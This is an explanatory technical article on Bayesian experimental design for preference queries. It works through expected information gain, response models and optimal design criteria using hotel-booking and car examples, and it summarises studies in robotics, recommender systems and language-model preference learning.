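# Bayesian experimental design and expected information gain for preference queries

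## How a system learns preferences by asking questions

Bayesian experimental design is a statistical method for deciding which data to collect. An experimenter expresses their current beliefs about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution, works out what each possible experiment might show, and runs the one that should help most. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) lists successful uses in psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering. The method also works when the unknown quantity is what a person wants and the experiment is a question to that person. Shopping sites, financial advisers and AI assistants all need to choose their questions carefully, because people seldom state their preferences in full and lose patience long before anyone could ask them everything.

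A query is a question put to the person, most often about which of two options they prefer. Comparisons are popular because people find it much easier to choose between two things than to put a number on how much they like each one. To interpret the answers, researchers assume that the person has a reward function (economists call it a utility function), which scores every option by how much the person values it. θ stands for the function's unknown parameters. For cars, θ might hold one weight for fuel economy, one for engine size and one for colour, and a car's score u(x; θ) would be the weighted sum of its features. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, call this assumption a methodological convenience. People often work out what they want while choosing, so a complete reward function may not exist beforehand.

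### The asking loop

Viappiani and Boutilier describe a procedure that most systems of this kind follow.

1. Start with a prior: a probability for every candidate θ before the person has answered anything.
2. Choose a query and put it to the person.
3. Observe the answer.
4. Update the probabilities in the light of the answer. The new distribution is the posterior.
5. Go back to step 2, unless it is time to stop. Then recommend the option with the highest expected value.

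The word "belief" covers the current distribution over θ at any point in the loop, prior or posterior. Step 4 uses Bayes' rule. If q is the query and y the answer,

P(θ | y, q) = P(y | θ, q) × P(θ) / P(y | q).

P(y | θ, q) is the response model, the assumed probability that a person with parameters θ would give answer y to query q. The denominator P(y | q) is the same probability averaged over the prior, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next query. Because the updates multiply together, the order of the answers does not affect the final posterior, provided that the person's θ stays fixed and each answer depends only on θ and the query.

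Viappiani and Boutilier also study a version of the loop without probabilities. The system keeps the set of all θ consistent with every answer so far and recommends the option whose worst possible shortfall is smallest. This needs no prior, but a single misclick can permanently rule out the true θ. Viappiani and Boutilier identify the difficulty with noisy answers as the approach's main limitation.

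### A hotel for an unknown guest

Suppose an assistant has to book a hotel for a guest it knows nothing about, except that guests come in three types. T1 wants quiet and likes a pool, T2 wants quiet and likes a gym, and T3 wants nightlife. Here θ is just the guest's type. The prior is 0.4 for T1, 0.4 for T2 and 0.2 for T3. Six rooms are on offer:

| Option | Value to T1 | Value to T2 | Value to T3 | Expected value under the prior |
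|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, quiet hotel | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| b, nightlife hotel | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| c, plain hotel with pool | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| d, plain hotel with gym | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| e, basic room | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f, basic room identical to e | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column weights each value by the probability of the guest type. With no questions allowed, the assistant should book the quiet hotel.

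Now let it ask one of three queries: a or b, c or d, e or f. The guest names the truly preferred option 90% of the time and picks at random when indifferent. That fixes the response model completely:

| Query | Chance that T1 names the first option | Chance that T2 does | Chance that T3 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| c or d | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| e or f | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

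If the assistant asks "a or b?" and the guest answers "b", the assistant multiplies each type's prior probability by the chance that a guest of that type would answer "b": 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for T1, the same for T2, and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for T3. These products add up to 0.26, the probability of the answer "b" before the guest spoke. Dividing each product by 0.26 gives 0.15, 0.15 and 0.69, so the probability that this is a nightlife guest (T3) has risen from 0.20 to 0.69.

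Of every 26 guests who answer "b", 18 want nightlife and 8 want quiet but named the wrong hotel, so the probability that such a guest wants nightlife is about 0.69. This is lower than 0.9, even though guests answer correctly nine times out of ten, because quiet guests are four times as common as nightlife guests and give many of the "b" answers by mistake. The booking should still change, because the nightlife hotel now has an expected value of 6.9 and the quiet one 3.1.

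If the assistant repeats the question and hears "b" again, T3 climbs to 0.95. If it hears "a" instead, the two answers cancel and the belief returns exactly to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. (This treats each slip as a fresh accident. A guest who misread the question once may well misread it again.)

Systems that skip this arithmetic do badly, though with three guest types anyone can do it on paper. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a flight-booking task with 624 possible travellers, who differ in how much they like or dislike late departures, long flights, stops and high prices. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted. A program that starts with equal probabilities for all 624 and applies Bayes' rule exactly was right 58% of the time on new flights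 after one round and 81% after five. People who played the assistant for a subset of the travellers reached 47%. None of eight language models, all from 2024 and early 2025, got past 58%, where guessing would give 33%, and most hardly improved after the first round. van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, add that such models often fall back on a rule of thumb, for instance that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Because no one in this task chose which flights came up, the gap between the program and the other players measures only how well they update, not how well they choose questions.

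Training can close much of the gap. Qiu and colleagues trained smaller models to copy the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its wrong early guesses, and these models did better than others trained on the correct answers. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined one of these models. They could read an approximate belief about the traveller from its middle layers, and altering that belief partly shifted the recommendations. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) instead does some of the bookkeeping outside the model. It found that a language model still proposes hypotheses that earlier answers have ruled out, even with the whole conversation in its context, so its system checks each hypothesis against every past answer and drops the ones that fail.

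### Where the prior comes from

The probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 were arbitrary, but a working system needs a source for them. Equal probabilities are the simplest choice, and Qiu and colleagues used them. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026), which questions investors and then recommends a portfolio, takes its probabilities from a national survey and starts each new user from the segment of the population that the user resembles. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns which preferences go together from the complete preference profiles of earlier users. Someone who wants detailed explanations often wants worked examples too, so an answer about one also shifts the belief about the other. This kind of prior lets a system infer preferences it never asked about, so it can cover dozens of them in a handful of questions.

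### Three response models

The 0.69 in the hotel example depends as much on the 90% figure as on the prior. Three response models are common, and they differ in how the chance of a mistake changes with the distance between the options.

The hotel guest follows the constant-error model. In a query with k options, the person names each option other than the favourite with a small probability β, and the favourite with probability 1 − (k − 1)β. Tied favourites share their probability equally. The hotel example has k = 2 and β = 0.1. The error rate doesn't depend on how far apart the options are, so T1 picks wrongly between c and d, which are two points apart, as often as between a and b, which are ten points apart.

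Most people are more reliable when more is at stake, and the logit model allows for that. For two options x and y,

P(x over y | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ [u(x; θ) − u(y; θ)])).

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the model for paired comparisons in 1952, so it is also called the Bradley–Terry model. The constant γ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When two options differ in utility by 1/γ, the person picks the worse one about 27% of the time, and when they differ by 5/γ, this happens less than 1% of the time. As γ grows, the chance of a mistake approaches zero. Many writers divide by a "temperature" instead of multiplying by γ, so the temperature of 0.5 that Tiwari and colleagues use corresponds to γ = 2. For a query with more than two options, the chance of picking x is exp(γu(x; θ)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. Adding an option therefore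 never changes the relative odds of the others, an assumption that Viappiani and Boutilier count among the more controversial axioms in choice theory.

The probit model starts from a story about where mistakes come from, and Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, derive it that way. The person senses the value of each option with some random error, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and names whichever seems higher. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation √2σ, so

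P(x over y | θ) = Φ( [u(x; θ) − u(y; θ)] / (√2σ) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s. Plotted against the difference in value, the probit and logit curves look nearly alike. They part at the extremes, where probit makes blunders much rarer.

The choice of response model can greatly affect how much the system infers from an answer. If the hotel guest follows a logit response with γ = 1, the chance that a quiet guest says "b" falls from 0.1 to about 0.00005, because the two hotels are ten points apart. The same single answer now raises the probability of T3 from 0.20 to 0.9998. Under the constant-error model, no answer to a two-way query can multiply the odds between two guest types by more than nine (0.9 over 0.1). That model is crude, but it limits the effect of any one answer.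 The logit model supports far stronger conclusions from the same answer, so an accurate γ matters more. Real people may fit none of the three models. According to *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), answers can become unreliable when the options are too far apart to compare as well as when they are too close.

### Entropy

To say how uncertain a belief is, the field borrows entropy from information theory:

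H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all the possibilities and p is the probability of each. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has 0. The assistant's prior over the three guest types has 1.52 bits, a little below the maximum of 1.58 for three equally likely types. After the answer "b" to the first query, 1.20 bits remain.

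An answer can also raise the entropy, leaving the assistant less sure than before. If the guest had answered "a", the belief would have concentrated on the two quiet types, with an entropy of 1.15 bits. If the guest had then answered "b" to the same question, the belief would have returned to its starting point, at 1.52 bits.

### Stopping, deciding and the choice of query

Some systems stop after a fixed number of questions, such as the five that Bose and colleagues allow. Others stop when the person accepts a recommendation or when the remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold. Tiwari and colleagues measure the entropy of the portfolio ranking and stop once it has stayed below a threshold for several rounds. Two values of θ that rank every portfolio alike lead to the same recommendation, so the system doesn't need to ask questions to distinguish them.

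A system can decide well without identifying the user's exact preferences, θ. In the flight task, five choices among three flights have only 3⁵ = 243 possible outcomes, so no assistant could tell all 624 travellers apart. The Bayesian program still recommended the right flight four times in five.

Step 2 of the loop uses a policy, a rule that maps the queries and answers so far to the next query. Unlike a printed questionnaire, a good interviewer follows a policy that takes the answers into account. In experiments with simulated users, Bose and colleagues compared their Bayesian system with a questioner trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward at the end of each conversation). When two users gave different answers to the same question, the Bayesian system changed its next question 39–62% of the time, compared with 0–28% for the trained one. The Bayesian system's final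 responses also matched the users' preferences better, 80.8% against 68.5%, but most of that advantage came from the learned prior. Choosing the questions adaptively saved about one question per conversation, which is useful when the limit is five questions.

Of the three hotel queries, the assistant should not ask "e or f", because every guest answers it at random and the belief stays the same. The other two are harder to rank. "c or d" separates the pool-lovers from the gym-lovers. If the guest says "c", T1 rises to 0.72, T2 falls to 0.08, and T3 stays at 0.20. But the quiet hotel is still worth 8 and is still the best booking, and by symmetry the same holds if the guest says "d". "a or b" doesn't help tell the pool and gym types apart, but one of its answers changes which hotel is the best booking. The best query depends on whether the assistant is maximizing expected information gain,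 the average drop in entropy from the answer, or expected value of information, the average improvement in the booking.

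## Information gain: how much an answer is expected to teach

Statisticians worked with expected information gain (EIG) long before anyone used it in consumer surveys or robot training. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Claude Shannon's measure of information, devised for communication, to experiments. Lindley's measure includes a prior because how much people learn from an experiment depends on what they knew beforehand. It was meant for experiments intended to add to knowledge, not to inform a particular decision.

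### Why entropy

The textbook way to design an experiment is to assign a utility to every possible result and choose the design with the highest expected utility. Scientists can rarely say how valuable a result would be, so they maximize expected information instead. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, showed that this is also a case of maximizing expected utility.

Imagine a scientist whose only task after the experiment is to announce a probability for every value of θ. When the truth comes out, the scientist receives a payoff u(r, θ), where r is the announced distribution. A much later blog post under the same title, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, goes through the conditions on this payoff. It must be strictly proper, which means that the scientist always does best by announcing what they really believe. It must be local: only the probability that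 the scientist gave to the true value counts, however they spread the rest. It must also vary smoothly with the announced probabilities. The only payoff that meets these conditions is a logarithm,

u(r, θ) = A log r(θ) + B(θ),

where A is a positive constant and B can be any function of θ. An honest scientist with belief P then expects a payoff of −A × H(P) plus the average of B. When the experiment lowers the entropy, the expected payoff rises by A times the drop. The B terms cancel, because the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each answer is, average back to the prior. For this scientist, the design with the highest EIG is the design with the highest expected utility.

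*Changes in Utility as Information* credits I. J. Good with discussing the logarithmic case as early as 1969. Other payoffs lead to other measures. The paper also considers a payoff of 1 for naming the true value and 0 for naming any other. A belief is then worth its highest probability, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided.

Locality is the condition most open to dispute, and the blog post concedes that it is harder to motivate than honesty. Suppose the hotel guest is T1, who wants quiet and a pool. A report of 0.6 for T1 and 0.4 for T2 earns the same payoff as a report of 0.6 for T1 and 0.4 for T3. Yet the guest loses nothing if T1 is mistaken for T2, since both belong in the quiet hotel, and loses ten points if T1 is mistaken for T3. A local payoff does not account for some mistakes being worse than others. EIG therefore suits a system that will use its knowledge for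 many purposes, or for purposes not yet specified, better than one that has a single booking to make.

### Rewriting the formula

The definition of EIG for a query q is

EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | q) H(θ | y, q),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. H(θ) is the entropy of the current belief and H(θ | y, q) the entropy of the posterior after answer y. Two rewritings of this formula are worth following, because the last one makes the method practical.

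Think of drawing many pairs (θ, y): first a θ from the belief, then an answer from the response model. H(θ) is the average of −log₂ P(θ) over such pairs, and the expected posterior entropy is the average of −log₂ P(θ | y, q). Subtracting one from the other gives

EIG(q) = average of log₂ [ P(θ | y, q) / P(θ) ].

Holding the answer y fixed and averaging over the posterior gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from prior to posterior, which measures how much the answer changes the belief. It is zero if the belief does not change and positive otherwise, so EIG, the expected KL divergence, cannot be negative.

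The entropy drop and the KL divergence can differ for a single answer, but they are equal on average. Suppose the guest is asked "a or b?", where "a" is the quiet hotel and "b" is the nightlife hotel. If the guest says "a", the entropy falls by 0.37 bits and the KL divergence is 0.20 bits. If the guest says "b", the entropy falls by 0.32 bits, but the KL divergence is 0.82 bits, because "b" is the surprising answer and shifts the probabilities more. Weighted by the chance of each answer (0.74 and 0.26), both measures average 0.358 bits. When a "b" cancels an earlier "a", the entropy goes back up, but the KL divergence for the second answer is still positive, at 0.35 bits.

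For the other rewriting, Bayes' rule implies that P(θ | y, q) / P(θ) equals P(y | θ, q) / P(y | q). Replacing the first ratio by the second turns the formula inside out:

EIG(q) = H(y | q) − Σ P(θ) H(y | θ, q).

Here the sum runs over θ, and both entropies are of the answer y. H(y | q) is the system's uncertainty about what the person will say. The sum is the average uncertainty that would remain, because of the person's own unreliability, if the system already knew θ. The difference is called the mutual information between y and θ. It is symmetric, so learning the answer reduces uncertainty about θ by as much, on average, as learning θ would reduce uncertainty about the answer.

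Rainforth and colleagues note that the EIG has another advantage over classical criteria based on Fisher information. It stays the same if we describe θ in different units or by a different formula.

### Why the answer's entropy is easier to compute

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, based their algorithm BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) on the version with answer entropies. The score is high when each candidate θ predicts the answer confidently but the candidates disagree, so the system cannot predict it.

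For preference queries the gain in convenience is large. The answer to a comparison has two possible values, so each entropy is that of a coin,

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

however complicated θ may be. Computing the entropy of θ itself is much harder. A grid over its possible values grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and entropies estimated from samples are notoriously biased. If θ is a whole function with infinitely many dimensions, its entropy is not even well defined.

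BALD also needs far fewer updates, because it scores every candidate query from the system's current belief about θ. Computing the drop in the entropy of θ directly requires a separate posterior for every possible answer to every query. With a catalogue of 1,000 options, which contains 499,500 pairs, the system would have to compute 999,000 hypothetical posteriors before asking its first question.

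### Scoring the hotel queries

In the hotel assistant example, the entropy of a guest's answer is h(0.9) = 0.469 bits if the guest answers correctly 90% of the time, and 1 bit if the guest picks at random.

| Query | Chance that the guest names the first option | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy once the guest type is known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 0.74 | 0.827 | 0.469 | 0.358 |
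| c or d | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| e or f | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The 0.575 is 0.8 × 0.469 + 0.2 × 1, because the one in five guests who want nightlife have no preference between c and d. An assistant that maximizes EIG will therefore ask "c or d?", the question about pools and gyms, even though neither answer can change the booking.

Because guests answer wrongly 10% of the time, no two-way query can give this assistant more than 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. "c or d" falls short of that limit because some guests answer it at random, and "a or b" does because the assistant can partly predict the answer. Most of the 0.358 bits from "a or b" come from the minority who want nightlife. Their answers raise the log probability of the correct type by 1.32 bits on average, compared with 0.12 for the quiet guests, whose answers mostly confirm what the assistant already thought.

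If the assistant asks "c or d?" and hears "c", asking the same question again has an EIG of only 0.226 bits. The EIG of "a or b?" is still 0.358 bits, so the assistant asks that next.

### The least predictable answer

A simpler rule, called maximum entropy sampling, is to skip the subtraction and ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Houlsby and colleagues explain that it was proposed for regression problems in which every measurement is equally noisy. In those problems the subtracted term is the same for every candidate, so leaving it out does not change the ranking.

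People answer some questions more noisily than others. In the hotel table, "c or d" and "e or f" tie for the least predictable answer, at 1 bit of entropy each. Suppose the assistant always asks the question with the least predictable answer, happens to choose "c or d", and the guest says "c". The entropy is now 0.80 bits for a repeat of that question, still 0.83 for "a or b", and still 1 for "e or f", so the assistant asks "e or f" next. Those two rooms are identical, so the reply does not change the assistant's belief, and it asks the same question in every later round.

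Volume removal, a popular rule in robotics, has much the same problem. It picks the query whose answer should eliminate the most probability from the belief before rescaling. For two-option queries its score is 2p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of the first option. This score is highest at p = 0.5, so the rule ranks queries exactly as maximum entropy sampling does. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a query showing the same robot movement twice achieves the best possible score. In their view, the rule had worked in practice only because the search for a maximum usually stopped at some other query.

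A question that halves the range of possibilities can still teach little if its options are nearly identical. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely at first. Halving that range means asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, and hardly anyone could tell. EIG accounts for this through the subtracted term, which is large when the person would struggle to answer. Identical options have an EIG of zero, the lowest possible value.

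Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on both people and simulated users. Fifteen participants watched simulated robots and twelve watched a real one. All of them answered 15 questions from each rule without knowing which rule had chosen them. Participants rated the EIG questions as easier in every setting, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the final behaviour the robot learned from them. Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers to the EIG questions, particularly early on, and the robot learned faster from these questions in all four test environments.

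### BALD for an unknown reward function

The assistant's belief about its guest consists of three numbers, but in most real problems nobody knows even the shape of the reward function f. Houlsby and colleagues follow Chu and Ghahramani in placing a Gaussian process over f, which is a probability distribution over functions. The values f(x) of any finite set of options are jointly normal, and a kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values of two options. A kernel that is large for similar options expresses the assumption that people value similar things similarly.

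A comparison between u and v depends on f only through the difference g(u, v) = f(u) − f(v). Differences of jointly normal values are normal too, so g also follows a Gaussian process, with the kernel

k_pref((u, v), (u′, v′)) = k(u, u′) + k(v, v′) − k(u, v′) − k(v, u′).

Houlsby and colleagues call this a preference judgement kernel. Swapping u and v reverses the sign of g, so the chance of preferring u to v and the chance of preferring v to u always add up to 1. Rescaling f so that √2σ = 1 reduces the probit response model to

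P(u over v | f) = Φ(g(u, v)).

This has the same form as binary classification with a Gaussian process, except that each input is a pair. Any program that does such classification can learn preferences if it uses the new kernel.

After some answers, the belief about g(u, v) for a particular pair is approximately normal, with mean μ and variance s². The entropy of the answer is then h(Φ(μ / √(s² + 1))). The average entropy given f has no exact formula, but the curve h(Φ(z)) is almost indistinguishable from the bell curve exp(−z² / (π ln 2)), which is easy to average. The closed-form score is

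EIG(u, v) ≈ h(Φ(μ / √(s² + 1))) − C exp(−μ² / (2(s² + C²))) / √(s² + C²),

with C = √(π ln 2 / 2), about 1.04.

The best pairs to ask about are those where the model gives both answers equal probability but also predicts that the person has a strong preference. For example, suppose the kernel is 1 between an option and itself, 0.9 between nearly identical options and 0 between unrelated ones. Before any answers, μ is 0, so both answers to every comparison are equally likely. The variance of g is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2 for two nearly identical options and 2 for two unrelated ones, which gives scores of 0.08 and 0.41 bits. If the variance is 2 but the model already predicts that the person prefers u, with μ = 2, the score is 0.23 bits.

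Houlsby and colleagues found that the bell-curve shortcut lost only 0.16% of the available information on a cancer dataset, whereas treating the belief as normally distributed lost 7% or more.

### How well it performs

Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with up to nine other methods on 12 datasets and three small artificial problems. Nine of the datasets were classification tasks and three were preference tasks, made by turning regression data into comparisons. No person answered any of the questions. Each method chose which examples to have labelled, and the researchers tracked accuracy on a separate test set as the labels accumulated.

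BALD clearly beat random selection on both kinds of task and was the best or close to the best method on every dataset. On the classification tasks, the closest competing method needed a median of 1.4 more labels than BALD to reach at least 97.5% of the performance possible with the whole pool, a gap small enough to call a tie. That method chose labels to reduce expected errors on the test items, so it needed those items in advance, and it took far more computing time. Maximum entropy sampling matched BALD on several real datasets, probably because they contained little noise, but did badly on an artificial problem with a block of noisy points at the boundary between the classes.

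BALD did poorly for the first few labels on one of the preference tasks. Houlsby and colleagues suspect the cause was the kernel's settings, which they had fixed in advance to keep the comparison fair. With so little data, unsuitable settings can produce confident but wrong estimates of which questions matter. They suggest picking the first few queries at random and then tuning the settings.

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) derived a similar closed-form score and tested it in a mini-golf experiment with ten users. Each user privately gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9, and a robot arm had to learn which one to aim for. The robot knew neither the scores nor where the targets were, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. After 15 comparisons chosen by EIG, it predicted 74% of a user's answers to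 new random questions, against 62% after 15 random comparisons. Users rated its best shot 6.9 out of 9 after the EIG comparisons and 5.1 after the random ones. The accuracy figures are rough because there were only five test questions per user, but the ratings also favored EIG.

A third version of the robot also chose its questions by EIG but assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of speed and angle. Such a reward is always highest at the extremes, so it cannot favour a target in the middle and could not represent what the users wanted. Choosing questions by EIG did not make up for this limitation. This version scored 62% on accuracy, no better than random questions, and 3.4 for its best shot.

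### Choices, rankings and other kinds of answer

The formula works with any number of options. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık et al.) lets the person pick a favourite from K options, with the logit model giving the chance of each pick. The entropies are then taken over K possible answers, and the maximum information gain from a query rises from 1 bit to log₂ K bits. The paper estimates both entropies by averaging over sampled values of θ. It also allows the reply "about equal" to a two-option query, which reduced the number of wrong answers in simulation.

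A full ranking can provide even more information. Four options have 24 possible orders, so ranking them can give up to 4.6 bits, compared with at most 2 for naming the favourite. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, uses EIG to choose both ranking queries and comparisons in which people say how strongly they prefer one option. The usual response model for rankings, Plackett–Luce, treats a ranking as a series of logit choices in which the person picks a favourite, then a favourite from the remaining options, and so on.

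Rankings can also distinguish the reward functions in a mixture when pairs may not. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) studies answers from such a mixture, which might arise when people with different tastes share one robot. Its guarantee that enough answers will separate M reward functions holds only when M is at most ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!, where K is the number of options in each ranking. For two reward functions, the guarantee requires at least six options per ranking.

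Ranking six items takes much more work than choosing between two, so bits per question can be a misleading measure. In their 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's EIG, for instance for the time it takes to answer, and stop asking once even the best query scores below zero. Someone still has to decide how many bits to subtract for each minute of the user's time.

Preference queries can take forms other than comparisons. In *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023) consider a decision maker with several goals, such as a drug developer weighing efficacy against side effects. Their system can show one candidate and ask which goal most needs improving, and it chooses both these questions and its comparisons by the same mutual information criterion. The quantity being learned can also vary. In *Targeted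 Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians' comparisons are used to estimate one treatment effect.

### A recent use: vibrations in a game controller

Researchers still use the rule much as Houlsby and colleagues wrote it. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies it to reward models that are neural networks. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot uses it to choose pairs of movements and directs the person's attention to particular features. The robot's response model leaves out features the person is not attending to, so differences in those features add nothing to the EIG.

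Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, used EIG to personalize the vibrations of an Xbox controller. Each vibration had four settings: intensity, rhythm, sharpness and the balance between the controller's two motors. Thirteen people made 40 comparisons each, in about 13 minutes on average, and rated their confidence in every choice from 1 to 5. The system treated low-confidence choices as noisier, so those choices changed its belief less. Because people rated their confidence only after seeing a question, the system assumed a fixed noise level when computing the EIG.

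The finished model predicted 92.3% of the choices in a validation round. The test was easier than that figure suggests, because the system built the pairs from its own estimates and most had a clear expected winner, such as the best vibration against the worst. As a more independent check, participants tuned a favourite by hand, and on average the model ranked it above 81% of all possible settings. The study had no comparison group with randomly chosen questions, so it cannot show how much of this came from using EIG.

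Zhang and colleagues give a practical reason for preferring EIG to a rule that looks only for the user's favourite. A car maker may have to cap the strength of a warning vibration, or keep the collision alert distinct from the lane-departure alert. If the system has learned only the user's favourite setting, and the cap rules it out, the system has to question the user again. A system that has learned the user's preferences across all the settings can recommend the best vibration that is allowed.

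## Optimal design criteria: how precisely the answers pin down the parameters

Statisticians also choose questions by how precisely the answers should let them estimate θ. This approach involves no entropies and, in its simplest form, no prior. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, trace its most popular version, D-optimal design, to a 1960 paper by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz. Many recent methods for choosing which language-model responses people should compare build on D-optimal design.

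### The information in one comparison

Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights θ, and that the person follows the logit model. Let x now stand for the difference between the two options' features. If one car beats another by 2 points on fuel economy and ties with it on engine size, x = (2, 0). The difference in utility is θᵀx, which multiplies each weight by the matching entry of x and adds up the results. The logit probability of the first option is then

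p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θᵀx)),

where θ has absorbed the constant γ.

Let y be 1 if the person picks the first option and 0 otherwise. The log probability of the answer is y θᵀx − log(1 + exp(θᵀx)), and its slope with respect to θ is (y − p)x. Where the slope is steep, a small change in θ makes the answer much more or less likely, so the answer helps to tell neighbouring values of θ apart. Fisher information is the average squared slope. Since y − p equals 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p, its average square is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The Fisher information of the comparison is therefore

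I(x) = p(1 − p) xxᵀ,

where xxᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th entries of x.

The information from separate answers adds up to a total, M. No unbiased estimate of θ can have a smaller covariance than M⁻¹, and with many answers the covariance of the usual estimate comes close to that limit.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice, 0.09 when the person picks the first option 90% of the time, and 0.01 at 99%. A query at 99% therefore gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as an even choice between options that differ by the same amount. Doubling every difference between the options quadruples the factor xxᵀ. The ideal query offers two very different options that the person likes about equally, such as a very economical car and a very powerful one. The logit model probably overstates the value of such queries, because people's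 answers can become unreliable when the options differ that much.

With only one feature, the two factors in p(1 − p)x² conflict, because a bigger difference x makes the choice more lopsided. Their product is highest when the person picks the better option about 92% of the time. Choosing the comparison closest to a tie is therefore a good rule only among comparisons with equally large differences.

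Each answer also gives information along only one direction in parameter space. The system can't learn how much a person values engine size by comparing cars with identical engines, however many times it asks.

### Turning a matrix into a score

Each set of questions produces a matrix, and one set's matrix may be better than another's in some directions and worse in others. To rank the sets, a designer has to reduce each matrix to a single number. Statisticians label the common ways of doing this with letters.

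Suppose a system can ask 20 comparison questions, divided between economy questions with x = (2, 0) and engine questions with x = (0, 1). The current estimates of both weights are close to zero, so p is about ½ for every question. Each economy question then adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 to the first diagonal entry of M, and each engine question adds 0.25 to the second. The last column of the table shows the best way to divide the questions under each criterion.

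| Criterion | What it minimises | Economy / engine questions |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | The volume of the region of plausible θ, by maximising the determinant of M | 10 / 10 |
| A-optimal | The average variance of the parameters, from the trace of M⁻¹ | 7 / 13 |
| E-optimal | The variance in the least-known direction, by maximising the smallest eigenvalue of M | 4 / 16 |
| G-optimal | The largest prediction variance, xᵀM⁻¹x, over the comparisons of interest | 10 / 10 |
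| V-optimal | The average prediction variance over those comparisons | 10 / 10 |

The E-optimal plan asks 16 questions about engine size because each of those answers is less informative, and it takes that many to make the two weights equally precise. The G- and V-optimal plans aim for precise predictions of utility differences instead of precise weights. Economy differences are twice as large here, so an error in the economy weight affects predictions more.

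The A- and E-optimal plans also depend on the units. If the designer doubles the numbers used for engine size, both plans change to 10 / 10, while the other three stay the same.

The D- and G-optimal plans agree because, as Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved, the same division of questions achieves both aims when all measurements are equally noisy. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses D-optimal design to choose which pairs of an agent's behaviours people should label, gives the theorem in its modern form. Under the optimal plan, the worst prediction variance equals the number of parameters divided by the total weight of the questions, here 2 / (20 × 0.25) = 0.4. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to queries in which people rate or rank a list of answers.

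### The matrix depends on what the system is trying to learn

The designer needs θ to compute p, but θ is what the questions are meant to reveal. Designers handle this problem in several ways, each with a drawback.

Many systems plug in their current estimate of θ. This takes little computation, but a bad estimate can waste questions. If the estimate predicts an even choice and the person would pick the first option 99% of the time, the answer gives about a twenty-fifth of the predicted information. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) need a value before anyone has answered a question, so in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* they plug in the parameters of the language model they are about to train. They prove that the resulting plan is worse than the ideal one by at most a constant factor, which depends on how far training must move the model.

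A Bayesian designer instead averages the criterion over the belief about θ. In *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013) start from this average but find it too hard to compute, so they evaluate the criterion at the single most probable θ.

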